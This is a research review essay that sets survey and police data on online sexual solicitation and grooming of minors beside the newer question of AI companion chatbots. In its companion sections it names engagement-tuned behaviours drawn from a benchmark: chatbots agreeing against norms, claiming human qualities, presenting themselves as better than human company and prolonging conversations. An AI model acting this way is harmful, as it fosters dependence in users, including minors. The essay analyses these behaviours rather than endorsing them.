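# What Decades of Research on Online Risks to Children Imply for AI Companions

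## Online strangers, AI companions and the question of comparison

Research on online risks to children examines how internet use exposes minors (people under 18) to injury or distress. Since about 2000, researchers have surveyed young people, reviewed police files and tested school programmes, mostly to learn what other people do to minors online and what protects them. Many minors now also have long personal conversations with AI companions, chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants. Researchers have studied those conversations for only a few years. The older findings can help fill the gap, but only if they still hold when a minor is talking to software instead of a person.

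### What research on online risk has covered

American researchers in the 2000s mostly studied three kinds of online danger to minors: sexual solicitation, harassment and problematic content. Schrock and boyd (2008) used these categories in *Online Threats to Youth*, their review of hundreds of studies for the Internet Safety Technical Task Force, which grew out of a joint statement by state attorneys general and MySpace. In the surveys, a sexual solicitation is an unwanted online request for sexual talk, information or acts, and it may come from a person of any age, including a classmate. Harassment includes cyberbullying. Problematic content is mainly pornography and violent material, whether the minor sought it out or found it by accident.

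EU Kids Online, a European research network, instead classified risks by the child's role. Its 2009 scheme distinguished content the child receives, contact in which the child takes part in something an adult began, and conduct among peers. *The 4Cs* (Livingstone and Stoilova, 2021) added contract, which covers risks from commercial arrangements that bind or exploit a child, such as unfair terms of service or the harvesting of personal data. Schools still use a version of this scheme. England's statutory guidance sorts online risks into content, contact, conduct and commerce, as Govender explains in *The 4 Cs of online safety*, written for the children's charity NSPCC. Sources sometimes put the same risk in different categories. *The 4Cs* lists sextortion, a threat to spread someone's sexual images, under contact, while a table from Better Internet for Kids (2025), a European programme, lists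 it under contract.

An AI companion does not fit neatly into any such classification of online risks. Livingstone and Stoilova define a contact risk as a potentially harmful interaction that an adult initiates, but no adult writes a chatbot's replies. A private conversation is hardly mass-produced content either, and the user has usually accepted a company's terms before the conversation begins.

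Contact with strangers nonetheless dominated the debate. Schrock and boyd describe "predators" as one of parents' greatest fears about the internet. They cite a 2007 survey in which 53 per cent of American adults agreed that online predators threatened the children in their households, and the television series *To Catch a Predator*, which drew a national audience. The fear predated the internet, and in the 1980s it centred on parks and streets. A grave crime by an outsider also makes a more memorable story than bullying by a classmate. According to Livingstone and Stoilova, pornography, cyberbullying and online grooming filled the agenda when EU Kids Online drew up its classification. Online grooming is an adult's use of online contact to draw a minor into sexual talk, images or acts.

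Schrock and boyd point out that two people who have been talking online are not necessarily strangers any more. After a few weeks of messages, an adolescent may regard the other person as a friend or a partner. An online stranger is therefore best understood as someone the minor first met online, however close the two later became.

### What an AI companion is

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, describes AI companions as chatbot apps that simulate personal relationships through human-like conversation. It counted more than 100 of them by early 2025, among them Character.AI and Replika. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, a 2026 study of Character.AI users, uses a shorter formula: a chatbot acting as a social partner. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is an assistant that its maker offers for tasks like writing, homework and looking things up.

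Both kinds of product usually run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. When a user writes, the app sends the model that message, the recent conversation and a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. The model then generates a reply piece by piece. In a companion app, the instructions describe a persona with a name, a temperament and a relationship to the user. Many apps also store facts or summaries from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones, so that the character can ask how yesterday's exam went. The service replies at any hour, however long the user stays on one subject.

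*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes how Replika users choose an avatar, a name and a type of relationship, such as friend or romantic partner, and can hold voice calls with the companion. Memory of past conversations keeps the relationship continuous.

The company behind the product also decides how the replies should sound. Developers tune a model by rewarding some kinds of answer over others, and a firm that earns money from subscriptions or in-app purchases gains when users come back. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, compares this to social media feeds, where companies treat likes and watch time as signs of value and optimise for them. Warmth and agreement could become targets in the same way. This argument about incentives doesn't show how any particular company has tuned its model. eSafety goes further and states that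 designers of companions often encourage ongoing interaction.

Some of the resulting behaviour is visible in the chatbot's replies. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for testing chatbots, lists replies that reinforce companionship, in which the chatbot agrees with the user even against common norms, describes itself as having human qualities, presents itself as better than human company, or keeps the conversation going after it has answered the question. Opposite replies remind the user that the chatbot is artificial or point them towards other people. A chatbot has a relational style when it writes as a caring social partner would.

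A general-purpose chatbot can write in that style too, and people use the two kinds of product in overlapping ways. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with the chatbot, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. People valued much the same things in both, including personal responses, emotional resonance and constant availability. Earlier research cited in the study found that about a fifth of ChatGPT users went to it for company or emotional support, and about a tenth of Replika users wanted practical help. These findings show that a chatbot's branding is not a reliable guide to how people use it, but they don't show how common such use is among adolescents, because the participants were adults and the new sample consisted of enthusiasts.

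According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), companions and assistants increasingly run on the same architecture, and they differ in relational purpose and the settings that serve it. Neugnot-Cerioli prefers to judge behaviour and patterns of interaction rather than product types, since a general chatbot "can become a companion in private". An AI companion is therefore most usefully defined as a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or emotional support.

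Lawmakers have faced the same difficulty. California's *SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, a 2025 law, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The system must give adaptive, human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York's law of the same year also refers to what the chatbot can retain about its user, which California's does not. California's law excludes bots used only for customer service and certain other business purposes, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that the wording might still cover ordinary virtual assistants.

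How researchers define companionship affects how many users they count. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) identified it in three ways: by users' stated main reason for chatting, by their own descriptions of the relationship, and by the share of companionship sessions in the chat histories that 237 participants donated. A survey question about only the main reason will not count a student who opens ChatGPT for help with an essay and stays to talk about a break-up.

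### How to read the evidence

Prevalence is the share of a group that has had an experience or a condition, often within a set period, such as the percentage of 10- to 17-year-olds who received a sexual solicitation in the past year. Estimating prevalence for a whole country requires a sample that resembles the country's population, which volunteers from one school or online forum do not. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Schrock and boyd found published figures for cyberbullying that ranged from 4 to 46 per cent, and attributed part of the variation to wording.

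Exposure to online risks can be common without harm being common. Livingstone and Stoilova define risk as the probability of harm, and harm as damage to a child's emotional, physical or mental wellbeing. A child who sees pornography has encountered a risk, but whether harm follows depends on the material, the child and the help available.

A risk factor is a trait, circumstance or behaviour that goes with a higher chance of harm. Kraemer (2009), in *Epidemiological Methods*, also requires the factor to come before the harm. Meeting either definition does not make a factor a cause. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, use a working definition of a cause as something that changes an outcome when it is itself changed. They give the example of a finding that people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. Income and education explain the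 link because they lead to both more books and better dental care. Statisticians call such a shared influence a confounder. Bookshelf ownership might still help a dentist predict who has healthy gums, but giving people bookshelves would not prevent gum disease.

Studies often express the strength of a link as an odds ratio. Bowes, Joinson and colleagues (2015), in *Peer victimisation during adolescence and its impact on depression in early adulthood*, asked British 13-year-olds about bullying and assessed them for depression at 18. Leaving out those who reported only occasional bullying, the results fit in a two-by-two table:

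| At age 13 | Depressed at 18 | Not depressed at 18 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frequently bullied | 101 | 582 | 683 |
| Not bullied | 98 | 1,671 | 1,769 |

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. The odds of depression were 101/582, or 0.174, for the frequently bullied and 98/1,671, or 0.059, for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.96, where 1 would have meant no difference. Risk is the number of people who have the outcome divided by everyone in the group. At 18, 14.8 per cent of the frequently bullied were depressed, against 5.5 per cent of the others. Their risk was about 2.7 times as high, or roughly nine extra cases per hundred people. About 85 per cent of the frequently bullied were not depressed.

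An odds ratio gives little idea of the size of a problem, and Kraemer advises against using it for that purpose. An odds ratio of 3 can describe a rise from 1 case in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, or a rise from about 33 per cent to 60 per cent, which is less than a doubling of the risk. Von Pressentin, Motlhatlhedi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world evidence for primary care*, caution that odds ratios may substantially overstate the ratio of risks once an outcome affects more than about a tenth of people.

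A cross-sectional study measures everything at one time, so it has difficulty separating cause from effect. If such a study found more loneliness among adolescents who use AI companions, loneliness might have led them to the chatbot, the chatbot might have made them lonelier, or bullying at school might have caused both. A longitudinal study follows the same people over time and can establish whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

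Measuring bullying before the outcome does not remove confounding. Among the 2,668 participants for whom Bowes and colleagues had complete data, the odds ratio for frequent bullying was 3.33. It fell to 2.32 after they adjusted for earlier emotional and behavioural problems, depressive symptoms at 13, family circumstances and other differences. The link remained, but the researchers could adjust only for what they had measured, and they say that observational data cannot establish a cause with certainty. When they used mothers' reports of bullying instead of the children's own, the adjusted odds ratio was 1.08, with no clear evidence of a link. Between a quarter and a half of the victims, depending on the type of bullying, had told no one at home.

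A randomised trial deals with confounding by assigning participants to treatments by chance. The groups then resemble each other on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so a later difference between them is evidence of the treatment's effect. Researchers can randomly assign people to a chatbot with a warmer or cooler style, or schools to a safety lesson. They cannot ethically assign a minor to an abuser, so evidence on the harm that strangers do comes from observational studies. Trials also often leave out important groups of people, as von Pressentin and colleagues note, and a four-week trial cannot show what happens after a year.

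### What must match for a finding to carry over

A finding that is sound in one setting may not hold in another. *External Validity* (2015) quotes the psychologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley, who asked in 1963 which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect extends to. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (2025) summarises a more recent checklist by Findley and colleagues, which covers mechanisms, settings, treatments, outcomes, units (the people studied) and time.

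Most discussions of this kind concern the same treatment in a new group of people. Here the "treatment" itself changes, from a human being to a chatbot, which puts more weight on how the harm comes about. For a finding about human strangers to hold for chatbots, four things must match:

- The young people affected must be alike in the respects that matter, such as age, sex and circumstances. What is true of 16-year-olds may be false of nine-year-olds.
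- The route to harm must be the same. In grooming, the route runs through an adult's intention, a growing trust and a sexual request. A finding that depends on one of those steps needs an equivalent step in the new case.
- The opportunity for harm must be comparable. This covers who or what can reach the minor, for how long, how privately, and who is likely to interrupt.
- The outcome must be the same injury. Evidence about sexual assault is no evidence about dependence or depression, although all of them count as harm.

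Findings depend on these conditions to different degrees. A prevalence figure is especially sensitive to opportunity, because more access can produce more cases by the same route. A risk factor depends heavily on the people and the route. A protective measure usually works by interrupting one step that leads to harm, so it may be useless where that step is missing, even if it worked well in its original setting. A finding that fails one of the conditions can still suggest what to test next. Meeting all four conditions does not make the original study any stronger. If a study of human strangers found a correlation without establishing a cause, it does not establish one for chatbots either.

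## What national surveys of young people found

In 1998 the head of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children told a US Senate subcommittee that he knew of no meaningful research on the risks children faced online. Congress responded by ordering a national survey. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire carried it out in 1999 and 2000, and repeated it in 2005 and 2010. Each of these three Youth Internet Safety Surveys used the same core questions with a new sample, so together they show how common the risks were and how that changed.

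### Solicitation and harassment from 2000 to 2010

Each survey reached about 1,500 internet users aged 10 to 17 by telephone. The interviewer first spoke to a parent and asked for permission, then chose a time when the young person could talk freely and questioned him or her for up to half an hour. *Trends in Youth Internet Victimization* (Jones, Mitchell and Finkelhor, 2012) explains that in households with several eligible children, the interviewer picked the one who used the internet most, which probably raised the figures a little.

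The researchers measured unwanted solicitation in the past year with three questions, one each about sexual talk, sexual information and sexual acts. They also counted any online sexual relationship with an adult as solicitation, even if the young person welcomed it, but found only nine such cases across the three surveys. They defined harassment as threats or other offensive behaviour, apart from solicitation, sent to the young person or posted about them.

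The percentages below come from Jones and colleagues, except those for distressing incidents, which come from *Trends in Unwanted Online Experiences and Sexting* (Mitchell, Jones and colleagues, 2014). An incident counted as distressing if it left the young person very or extremely upset or afraid, and as aggressive if the sender made contact offline or tried to.

| Experience in the past year (% of users aged 10 to 17) | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 |
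|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any unwanted sexual solicitation | 19 | 13 | 9 |
| Distressing solicitation | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Aggressive solicitation | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Any harassment | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Distressing harassment | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Unwanted exposure to pornography | 25 | 34 | 23 |

Solicitation fell by half between 2000 and 2010, while young people spent more time online. The share who used the internet for more than two hours on a typical day rose from 13 to 32 per cent. Aggressive solicitation did not change significantly, so most of the decline was in milder solicitation. Mitchell and colleagues counted 15 per cent of solicitations as aggressive in 2000 and 34 per cent in 2010. The share of 10- to 12-year-olds who reported a solicitation fell from 10 to 2 per cent, the steepest proportional fall of any age group. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, it fell from 23 to 14 per cent.

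Growing reluctance to take part might have produced some of this decline. The refusal rate among eligible households rose from 18 per cent in the first survey to 46 per cent in the second, which casts doubt on the first drop in solicitation. But the refusal rate was still 46 per cent in 2010, and solicitation fell again. Reports of harassment also rose in the same interviews, which would be unlikely if young people had simply become less willing to disclose bad experiences.

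Jones and colleagues suggest several reasons for the fall. Young people had moved from chat rooms to social networking sites, where they dealt more with people they already knew. Safety education may have made them warier, and well-publicised prosecutions may have deterred some people from soliciting them. The surveys cannot separate these explanations, though the details of the incidents fit the first. The share of solicitations that began in chat rooms fell from 64 per cent in 2000 to 16 per cent in 2010, when 58 per cent began on social networking sites. Over the same decade, the share that came from someone the young person already knew offline rose from 3 to 32 per cent. Almost half of the 2010 sample still used chat rooms, though that figure includes video chat services such as Skype.

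Harassment increasingly came from schoolmates. School friends and acquaintances were responsible for 23 per cent of incidents in 2000 and 58 per cent in 2010, while the share from people met online fell from 71 to 31 per cent. After 2005, harassment rose only among girls, from 10 to 15 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues find it more plausible that ordinary hostilities were moving online with the rest of teenage social life than that the internet was making young people crueller. Jones and colleagues point to other surveys in which bullying as a whole declined over the period.

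### Who was behind the solicitations

The 19 per cent, which politicians and journalists soon rounded to "one in five", was 286 of the 1,501 young people in the first survey. *Online Victimization* (Finkelhor, Mitchell and Wolak, 2000), the report on that survey, describes most of the incidents as brief and easily deflected. The young people typically logged off, left the site or blocked the sender. In three-quarters of incidents they were not very upset or afraid. Half the time they told nobody, and they told a parent about only a quarter of the incidents.

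Even the "aggressive" category was broad, including senders who asked to meet and those who mailed a letter. The Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention, the federal agency that supported the survey, reported in *Highlights of the Youth Internet Safety Survey* (2001) that none of the solicitations had led to sexual contact or assault.

A sample of 1,501 can miss something rare, though. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a survey of *n* people finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 0.2 per cent. Nearly 24 million people aged 10 to 17 were online regularly in 1999, and 0.2 per cent of them is about 48,000. The survey therefore shows that such assaults were uncommon among young internet users, but it cannot rule out thousands of them across the country. Finkelhor and colleagues likewise write that sexual relationships between minors and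 adults they had met online certainly occurred, but probably too seldom for a survey of this size to detect.

Nearly all the solicitors in 2000 (97 per cent) were people the young person had first met online. In that sense they were strangers, but few appeared to be middle-aged men. The young people put the sender's age as follows:

| Sender's apparent age, 2000 | All solicitations (%) | Aggressive solicitations (%) |
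|---|---:|---:|
| Under 18 | 48 | 48 |
| 18 to 25 | 20 | 27 |
| Over 25 | 4 | 7 |
| Unknown | 27 | 18 |

These ages are what the senders claimed or the recipients guessed. Almost none of the young people had met the sender, and an adult who wanted to approach a 13-year-old had an obvious reason to pose as a teenager. By 2010 interviewers were also asking how certain the young people were, and 55 per cent of those who gave an age for the sender were very or extremely certain of it. That year minors accounted for 42 per cent of solicitations and known or suspected adults for 45 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues say that the main source was other youth and young adults under 25. The figures support that wording, but not a claim that most senders were minors.

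In the first survey, 16 per cent of the young people had formed a close friendship with someone they met online, meaning someone they could talk to about things that really mattered to them. Only 3 per cent had such a friendship with an adult, usually one aged 18 to 25 who shared an interest such as role-playing games. Almost all of the young people with adult friends were 15 or older, and parents knew about roughly three-quarters of these friendships. Two of the 39 friendships with adults may have had a sexual aspect. Finkelhor and colleagues concluded that older teenagers were unlikely to see a blanket warning against befriending people online as realistic.

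The surveys have a more basic limitation as evidence on grooming, because the three questions cover only *unwanted* approaches. Jones and colleagues note that adults who succeed in these crimes typically make advances that the minor welcomes and finds flattering. A 14-year-old who believed she was in love with a man of 30 could have answered no to all three questions. Jones and colleagues therefore warn against treating the results as a measure of predation by adults, or the decline as evidence that predation had fallen.

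### How the definition changes the number

A later survey by the same research centre asked directly about welcome contact. In *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US*, Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn (2022) report on 2,639 adults aged 18 to 28, whom they asked in late 2021 about their lives before 18. Besides unwanted approaches, the questionnaire covered sexual images that someone had taken, shared or demanded without consent, sexual exchanges for money or goods, and sexual conversations or image-sharing with a person at least five years older, "even if you wanted to". The researchers then combined the answers in several ways, and the results differ by a factor of four:

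| Definition | Affected before 18 (% of respondents) | Offender known offline (% of those affected) | Offender known only online (%) | Offender not identified (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any online solicitation | 22.5 | 23.5 | 1.7 | 74.8 |
| Online child sexual abuse | 15.6 | 62.0 | 11.0 | 34.1 |
| Online grooming by an adult | 5.4 | 79.5 | 18.7 | 5.7 |

(Rows can add up to more than 100 because some people reported more than one episode.)

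The broadest count, 22.5 per cent, includes anyone who had received unwanted sexual questions (18.8 per cent), unwanted sexual talk (16.9 per cent) or unwanted requests for sexual acts (14.3 per cent). Many had experienced more than one of these. As in the earlier surveys, the sender could be anyone, and a single crude message from a classmate counted.

For online child sexual abuse, the researchers kept only the solicitations that came from a known adult. This reduced each of the three items to between 1.1 and 1.5 per cent, because most respondents did not know who had written to them. The researchers then added image offences by offenders of any age, commercial exchanges, and contact with a much older partner, which brought the total to 15.6 per cent. The category includes a 16-year-old boy sharing his ex-girlfriend's picture around the school, although few people would think of such a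 case when they hear "child sexual abuse".

The grooming category includes solicitation, pressure for images, commercial exchanges and contact with an older partner, but only where an adult was responsible, and 5.4 per cent fell into it. Depending on the definition, the same questionnaire could therefore produce an accurate headline figure of more than one in five, about one in six or about one in nineteen.

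The lowest of the three figures may be too low. Although 8.6 per cent of respondents said yes to the question about a partner at least five years older, only 2.7 per cent were counted in the grooming category on the basis of that question. The gap is puzzling because most of those affected by online abuse were 13 or over, and anyone five years older than a 13-year-old is an adult. The category also leaves out solicitations by people of unknown age, some of whom must have been adults.

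Most of the identified offenders were people the respondent also knew in person. For online child sexual abuse, a third of those affected named a current or former partner, 23 per cent an acquaintance, and 15 per cent a friend or relative. Even for grooming, only 18.7 per cent named an adult they knew solely online. Since 5.4 per cent of the sample reported grooming, about 1 per cent of all respondents were groomed by such an adult, which is the survey's closest figure to the popular idea of an online predator. Among those groomed, 71 per cent reported an adult aged 18 to 25, and 26 per cent someone older. For solicitation, three-quarters of the senders remain unidentified. Finkelhor and colleagues caution against assuming that these were all adults or strangers, because classmates also have reasons to hide who they are.

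Online abuse mainly affected teenagers. About 82 per cent of those who had experienced it reported an episode between the ages of 13 and 17, and 16 per cent reported one at 12 or younger. Overall, 23.3 per cent of women reported online abuse, compared with 7.6 per cent of men.

Definitions also affect estimates of child sexual abuse as a whole. In *The prevalence of child sexual abuse with online sexual abuse added*, Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn (2024) used the same sample of 2,639 people. Two conventional questions, about sexual acts by a known adult and coercion by another young person, identified 13.5 per cent as victims. Adding the online offences raised the figure to 21.7 per cent. The increase is smaller than the 15.6 per cent who reported online offences because nearly half of them had also answered yes to a conventional question. Among women the rate rose from 19.8 to 31.6 per cent,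 and among men from 6.2 to 10.8 per cent.

Both figures describe the same people's childhoods, so the difference between them does not show a rise in abuse over time. The conventional questions had missed many of the people counted in the higher figure, especially those whose images someone had shared without consent and those who had been involved with an older partner. The size of the difference depends on how each figure was defined. The conventional questions asked only about adults the child knew, so they probably missed some offline abuse by strangers. When the researchers counted an older partner only if the respondent had been under 16, the combined figure was 19.7 per cent. The people who reported both kinds of abuse had the most symptoms of psychological distress as adults, but a survey at one point in time cannot show how much of that distress the online abuse had caused.

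*Perpetrators' Identity in Online Crimes Against Children* (Sutton and Finkelhor, 2023) pooled 32 studies and also found that most identified offenders were people the child knew. Acquaintances and family members made up 68 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 62 to 75. Minors made up 44 per cent, with a much wider interval of 28 to 60. Studies that used survey data found a higher proportion of young offenders than studies that used other sources, so the estimate for minors depends partly on the type of data.

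The 68 per cent figure covers only identified offenders, and a victim can name a classmate more easily than an anonymous account. If a third of all offenders went unidentified, as in the 2022 survey's category of online child sexual abuse, and every one of them were a stranger, the share of acquaintances and relatives would fall from 68 to about 45 per cent. Even under this extreme assumption, prevention aimed only at strangers would miss nearly half of these offences. In a separate analysis of emotional impact, *Which dynamics make online child sexual abuse and cyberstalking more emotionally impactful* (2023), Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn recommended more attention to offences by peers and acquaintances, particularly the misuse of sexual images.

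### Surveys in other countries

Evidence from lower-income countries was scarce for most of this period. *Technology mediation in child sexual exploitation and abuse in Africa and Asia* combines 12 nationally representative surveys from eastern and southern Africa and Southeast Asia, covering 11,912 internet users aged 12 to 17. In 2020–2021, 17 per cent had experienced some form of sexual exploitation or abuse involving technology. On social media or in online games, about 10 per cent had received unwanted sexual images and 8 per cent had received sexual comments that made them uncomfortable. Five per cent had been asked to talk about sex, and 4 per cent to do something sexual.

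These last two items come closest to the American solicitation questions. Much of the difference between the 17 per cent and the 9 per cent from the United States in 2010 could come from counting images and comments, so the figures do not show that the danger was twice as great.

Walsh and colleagues published some of the newest figures in 2025, which the Australian child-protection charity Bravehearts summarises in *Research + Reform*. Of the participants, 17.7 per cent had received an online sexual solicitation from an adult and 7.6 per cent had had a sexual image shared without their consent before they turned 18. The rate of solicitation by adults was 26.3 per cent among girls and 7.6 per cent among boys.

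The Australian rate is more than three times the American 5.4 per cent for grooming, even though the American category covers more kinds of contact. Australian adults may have approached more children, but the American researchers also discarded the roughly three-quarters of solicitations in which the sender's age was unknown. Including senders whom respondents believed to be adults would produce a much higher figure from the same experiences. The two surveys agree better on the gap between the sexes. Girls were about three times as likely as boys to report an approach by an adult in the Australian survey, and online abuse in general in the American one.

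The range of published estimates is even wider if it includes less carefully drawn samples. *Support, snacks, and a tailored approach to empower recovery*, a study of professionals who help abused children, cites recent prevalence figures from 12.55 to 85 per cent. Some come from large representative surveys and others from anonymous questionnaires on social media, where people with something to report may be more likely to respond. For unwanted solicitation alone, the 2024 article by Finkelhor and colleagues cites a pooled average of 11.5 per cent across nine surveys.

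### What surveys miss

Surveys pick up many incidents that never reach the police, but they depend on who answers and what they remember. The 2022 study has both problems. Some respondents were asked about events more than ten years earlier, which they may have forgotten or misremembered. The internet was also different then. Someone aged 28 in 2021 turned 13 in about 2006, a year after the second Youth Internet Safety Survey, when most solicitations still came through chat rooms and instant messaging.

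Only about 20 per cent of the invited panel members completed the questionnaire. The panel had been recruited by post, and most people who receive such a letter never join, so the cumulative response rate across both stages was 1 per cent. Finkelhor and colleagues say that such rates are not unusual in modern survey research, and that randomly recruited panels have compared well with more traditional methods. They also weighted the answers so that the sample matched the population in gender, education, income and other characteristics. Weighting cannot correct for differences that censuses do not record, so if people who had suffered abuse were more or less willing to take part, the estimates would be off by an unknown amount.

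The telephone surveys had a different sampling problem. Interviewers needed a parent's permission to speak to a child, so children whose parents refused, perhaps because something was wrong at home, were left out. Poorer families were also giving up landlines, so the 2010 survey added a sample of mobile numbers, but only 45 of its 1,560 interviews came from them.

Small differences in wording can make a result hard to use. *Estimating the economic burden attributable to online only child sexual abuse offenders* gives an example from Cyprus, where 5.9 per cent of people aged 15 to 25 said an adult had asked them to record themselves or appear live on the internet for sexual purposes. It is unclear how many were still children at the time, or whether the adult was a stranger. The article also notes that few surveys have used representative samples of children in the United Kingdom and that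 their questions are not standardised.

The American trend data end in 2010. The 2021 survey cannot extend them because its respondents were adults describing their whole childhood, not adolescents describing the past year, and it used an online panel instead of telephone interviews. It found a solicitation rate of 22.5 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in 2010, but a person has many more chances to receive an unwanted message in 18 years than in one. It is therefore unknown whether adolescents in the United States now receive more or fewer sexual solicitations than in 2010, and the gap covers the years in which smartphones became nearly universal and the first AI companions appeared.

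## What police files and hotline reports show

Police files contain many of the cases that surveys of unwanted approaches miss because the minor welcomed the adult's attention. An investigation can begin even if the minor never complains. The largest collection comes from the National Juvenile Online Victimization Study (N-JOV), in which researchers at the University of New Hampshire interviewed American investigators about their arrests. About a quarter of the crimes that began online first reached the police as missing-person reports. These victims had run away to be with the offender or had lied to their parents about where they were going.

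### The first national study of arrests

For the study described in *Online “Predators” and Their Victims* (Wolak, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2008), researchers wrote to 2,576 local, county, state and federal police agencies. They sampled agencies at random within groups and made sure to include many with special training or units for these crimes. The response rate was 88 per cent, and 385 agencies reported 1,723 cases that involved the internet, a victim under 18 and an arrest between July 2000 and June 2001. The researchers then completed 612 telephone interviews with investigators about randomly selected cases and weighted the answers to represent the whole country.

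In 129 of the 612 cases, the offender met a real victim online and then committed a sexual offence. The figures below describe those 129 cases. The figures on the offenders' ages and the victims' feelings come from *Internet-initiated sex crimes against minors* (Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell, 2004), and the rest come from Wolak and colleagues' 2008 article.

| Crimes that began online, arrests in 2000–2001 | Share (%) |
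|---|---:|
| Victims aged 13 to 17 | 99 |
| Victims aged 13 or 14 | 48 |
| Female victims | 75 |
| Offenders older than 25 | 76 |
| Offenders who posed as teenagers | 5 |
| Victims in love with the offender or feeling a close bond | 50 |
| Victims who met the offender for sex more than once (of those who did so at all) | 73 |
| Offenders who used threats or violence | 5 |

Most offenders and victims had met in chat rooms. The adult usually brought up sex in their online conversations, and most victims who went to a meeting expected sex. Offenders who deceived victims often promised love and romance when they mainly wanted sex. When violence occurred, it was mostly rape or attempted rape. No offender in the sample had abducted a victim by force, although Wolak and colleagues mention abductions elsewhere and the murder of a 13-year-old girl.

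Five per cent of 129 is only six or seven cases, so the figures for violence and for posing as a teenager are uncertain. Even if they were twice as high, both would still be uncommon in these arrests.

### Seduction, and why it still does harm

Statutory rape is sex with someone below the age of consent, which American states then set between 14 and 18, most often at 16. Most states exempted couples of similar age. Wolak and colleagues argue that the typical online case fits this offence much better than abduction or the molestation of small children. An adult, usually at least ten years older, won a teenager's trust and affection through conversation, and the teenager then met the adult voluntarily.

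Most of these offenders also did not match the clinical description of a paedophile, a person sexually attracted to children who have not reached puberty. No victim was younger than 12. Wolak and colleagues attribute this to young children using the internet less for communication, having more supervision and being less interested in romance. The first two reasons depend on how families used the internet in 2000. The 2021 survey of young adults found some victims of online abuse aged 12 or younger, though it also counted offences by other minors.

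The relationship is a crime even if the victim is willing, and Wolak and colleagues give several reasons to expect harm. Victims vary in how willing they are, and some in statutory rape cases have given in to pressure or intimidation. A 13-year-old has little experience of romance to help them judge an adult's promises, and is badly placed to negotiate with him about sex. Young adolescents with older partners report high rates of coerced intercourse. Most teenagers learn to handle romance with people their own age, where friends can see what is going on. Friends can't see a secret relationship with an adult, and online it may become intimate and intense more quickly. One in five offenders took sexual pictures of the victim or persuaded the victim to take them, and nobody can reliably retrieve such pictures once they have spread.

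Wolak and colleagues also cite studies that link intense sexual relationships in early and mid-adolescence to rule-breaking, other risky behaviour and neglected schoolwork. These are correlations, and earlier troubles may explain part of them. The police interviews cannot establish how much harm the relationships did, because investigators knew what the offender had done but did not follow the victim for years afterwards. The argument against sexual relationships between adults and minors also rests on the adult's greater power and experience, and on adults' responsibility towards minors.

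Expecting a violent predator can make the real offence harder to detect. A girl who regards a man of 30 as her boyfriend may not see herself as the victim of a crime. According to Wolak and colleagues, such a victim may be less willing to say what happened if investigators assume the man used force or trickery. Police files therefore probably record only a fraction of these relationships.

### What arrest numbers measure

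American police made an estimated 6,594 arrests for statutory rape in 2000. Over roughly the same period, they made about 500 arrests for sex crimes that began online, 95 per cent of which involved no force. These non-forcible cases made up about 7 per cent of all arrests for statutory rape, whether or not the estimate of 6,594 already includes them.

This figure is a share of arrests for statutory rape, although Wolak and colleagues describe it as a share of all statutory rapes. It could be too high, because saved messages may make an online case easier to prove, or too low, because teenagers may hide online relationships more successfully. The estimate does show that at the start of the decade police were arresting far more people for statutory rape that had begun offline than online. It is weak evidence of today's proportion, and the researchers expected the online share to grow.

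Arrests also depend on how easily the police can find an offender. A man who arranges to meet a teenager has to appear in person and leaves evidence of his messages and travel, so he is easier to catch than someone who collects images behind a false identity and never meets anyone. The finding that only 5 per cent posed as teenagers therefore applies to arrested offenders with identified victims, not to everyone who approaches minors online.

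Successive waves of the Crimes against Children Research Center's *National Juvenile Online Victimization Study (N-JOV)* estimated 2,577 arrests nationwide for technology-facilitated sexual exploitation of minors in 2000, 7,010 in 2006 and 8,144 in 2009. These totals include arrests for possessing abuse images. Taken alone, they suggest that such crimes were spreading rapidly.

Much of the first increase came from a change in policing. Officers posing as minors already accounted for a quarter of the arrests in the first wave, according to *Police Posing as Juveniles Online to Catch Sex Offenders* (Mitchell, Wolak and Finkelhor, 2005). Annual arrests from undercover operations rose from an estimated 826 in 2000 to 3,137 in 2006, according to *Growth and change in undercover online child exploitation investigations, 2000-2006* (Mitchell, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2010). That rise is about half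 of the whole increase. Undercover arrests grew fastest, by 988 per cent, in the federally funded Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces.

Over the same years, arrests for crimes with an identified victim rose by only a third. Some of those arrested were relatives or acquaintances of the child (Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell, 2009, *Law Enforcement Responses to Online Child Sexual Exploitation Crimes*).

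Undercover work also changes who appears in the files. Men who solicited an officer were somewhat older and more middle-class than those who solicited a real minor, and less likely to have a criminal record. Wolak and colleagues suggest that such men may have been easier to fool. Police discovered through the undercover operations that one in eight of them had also committed a crime against an actual minor.

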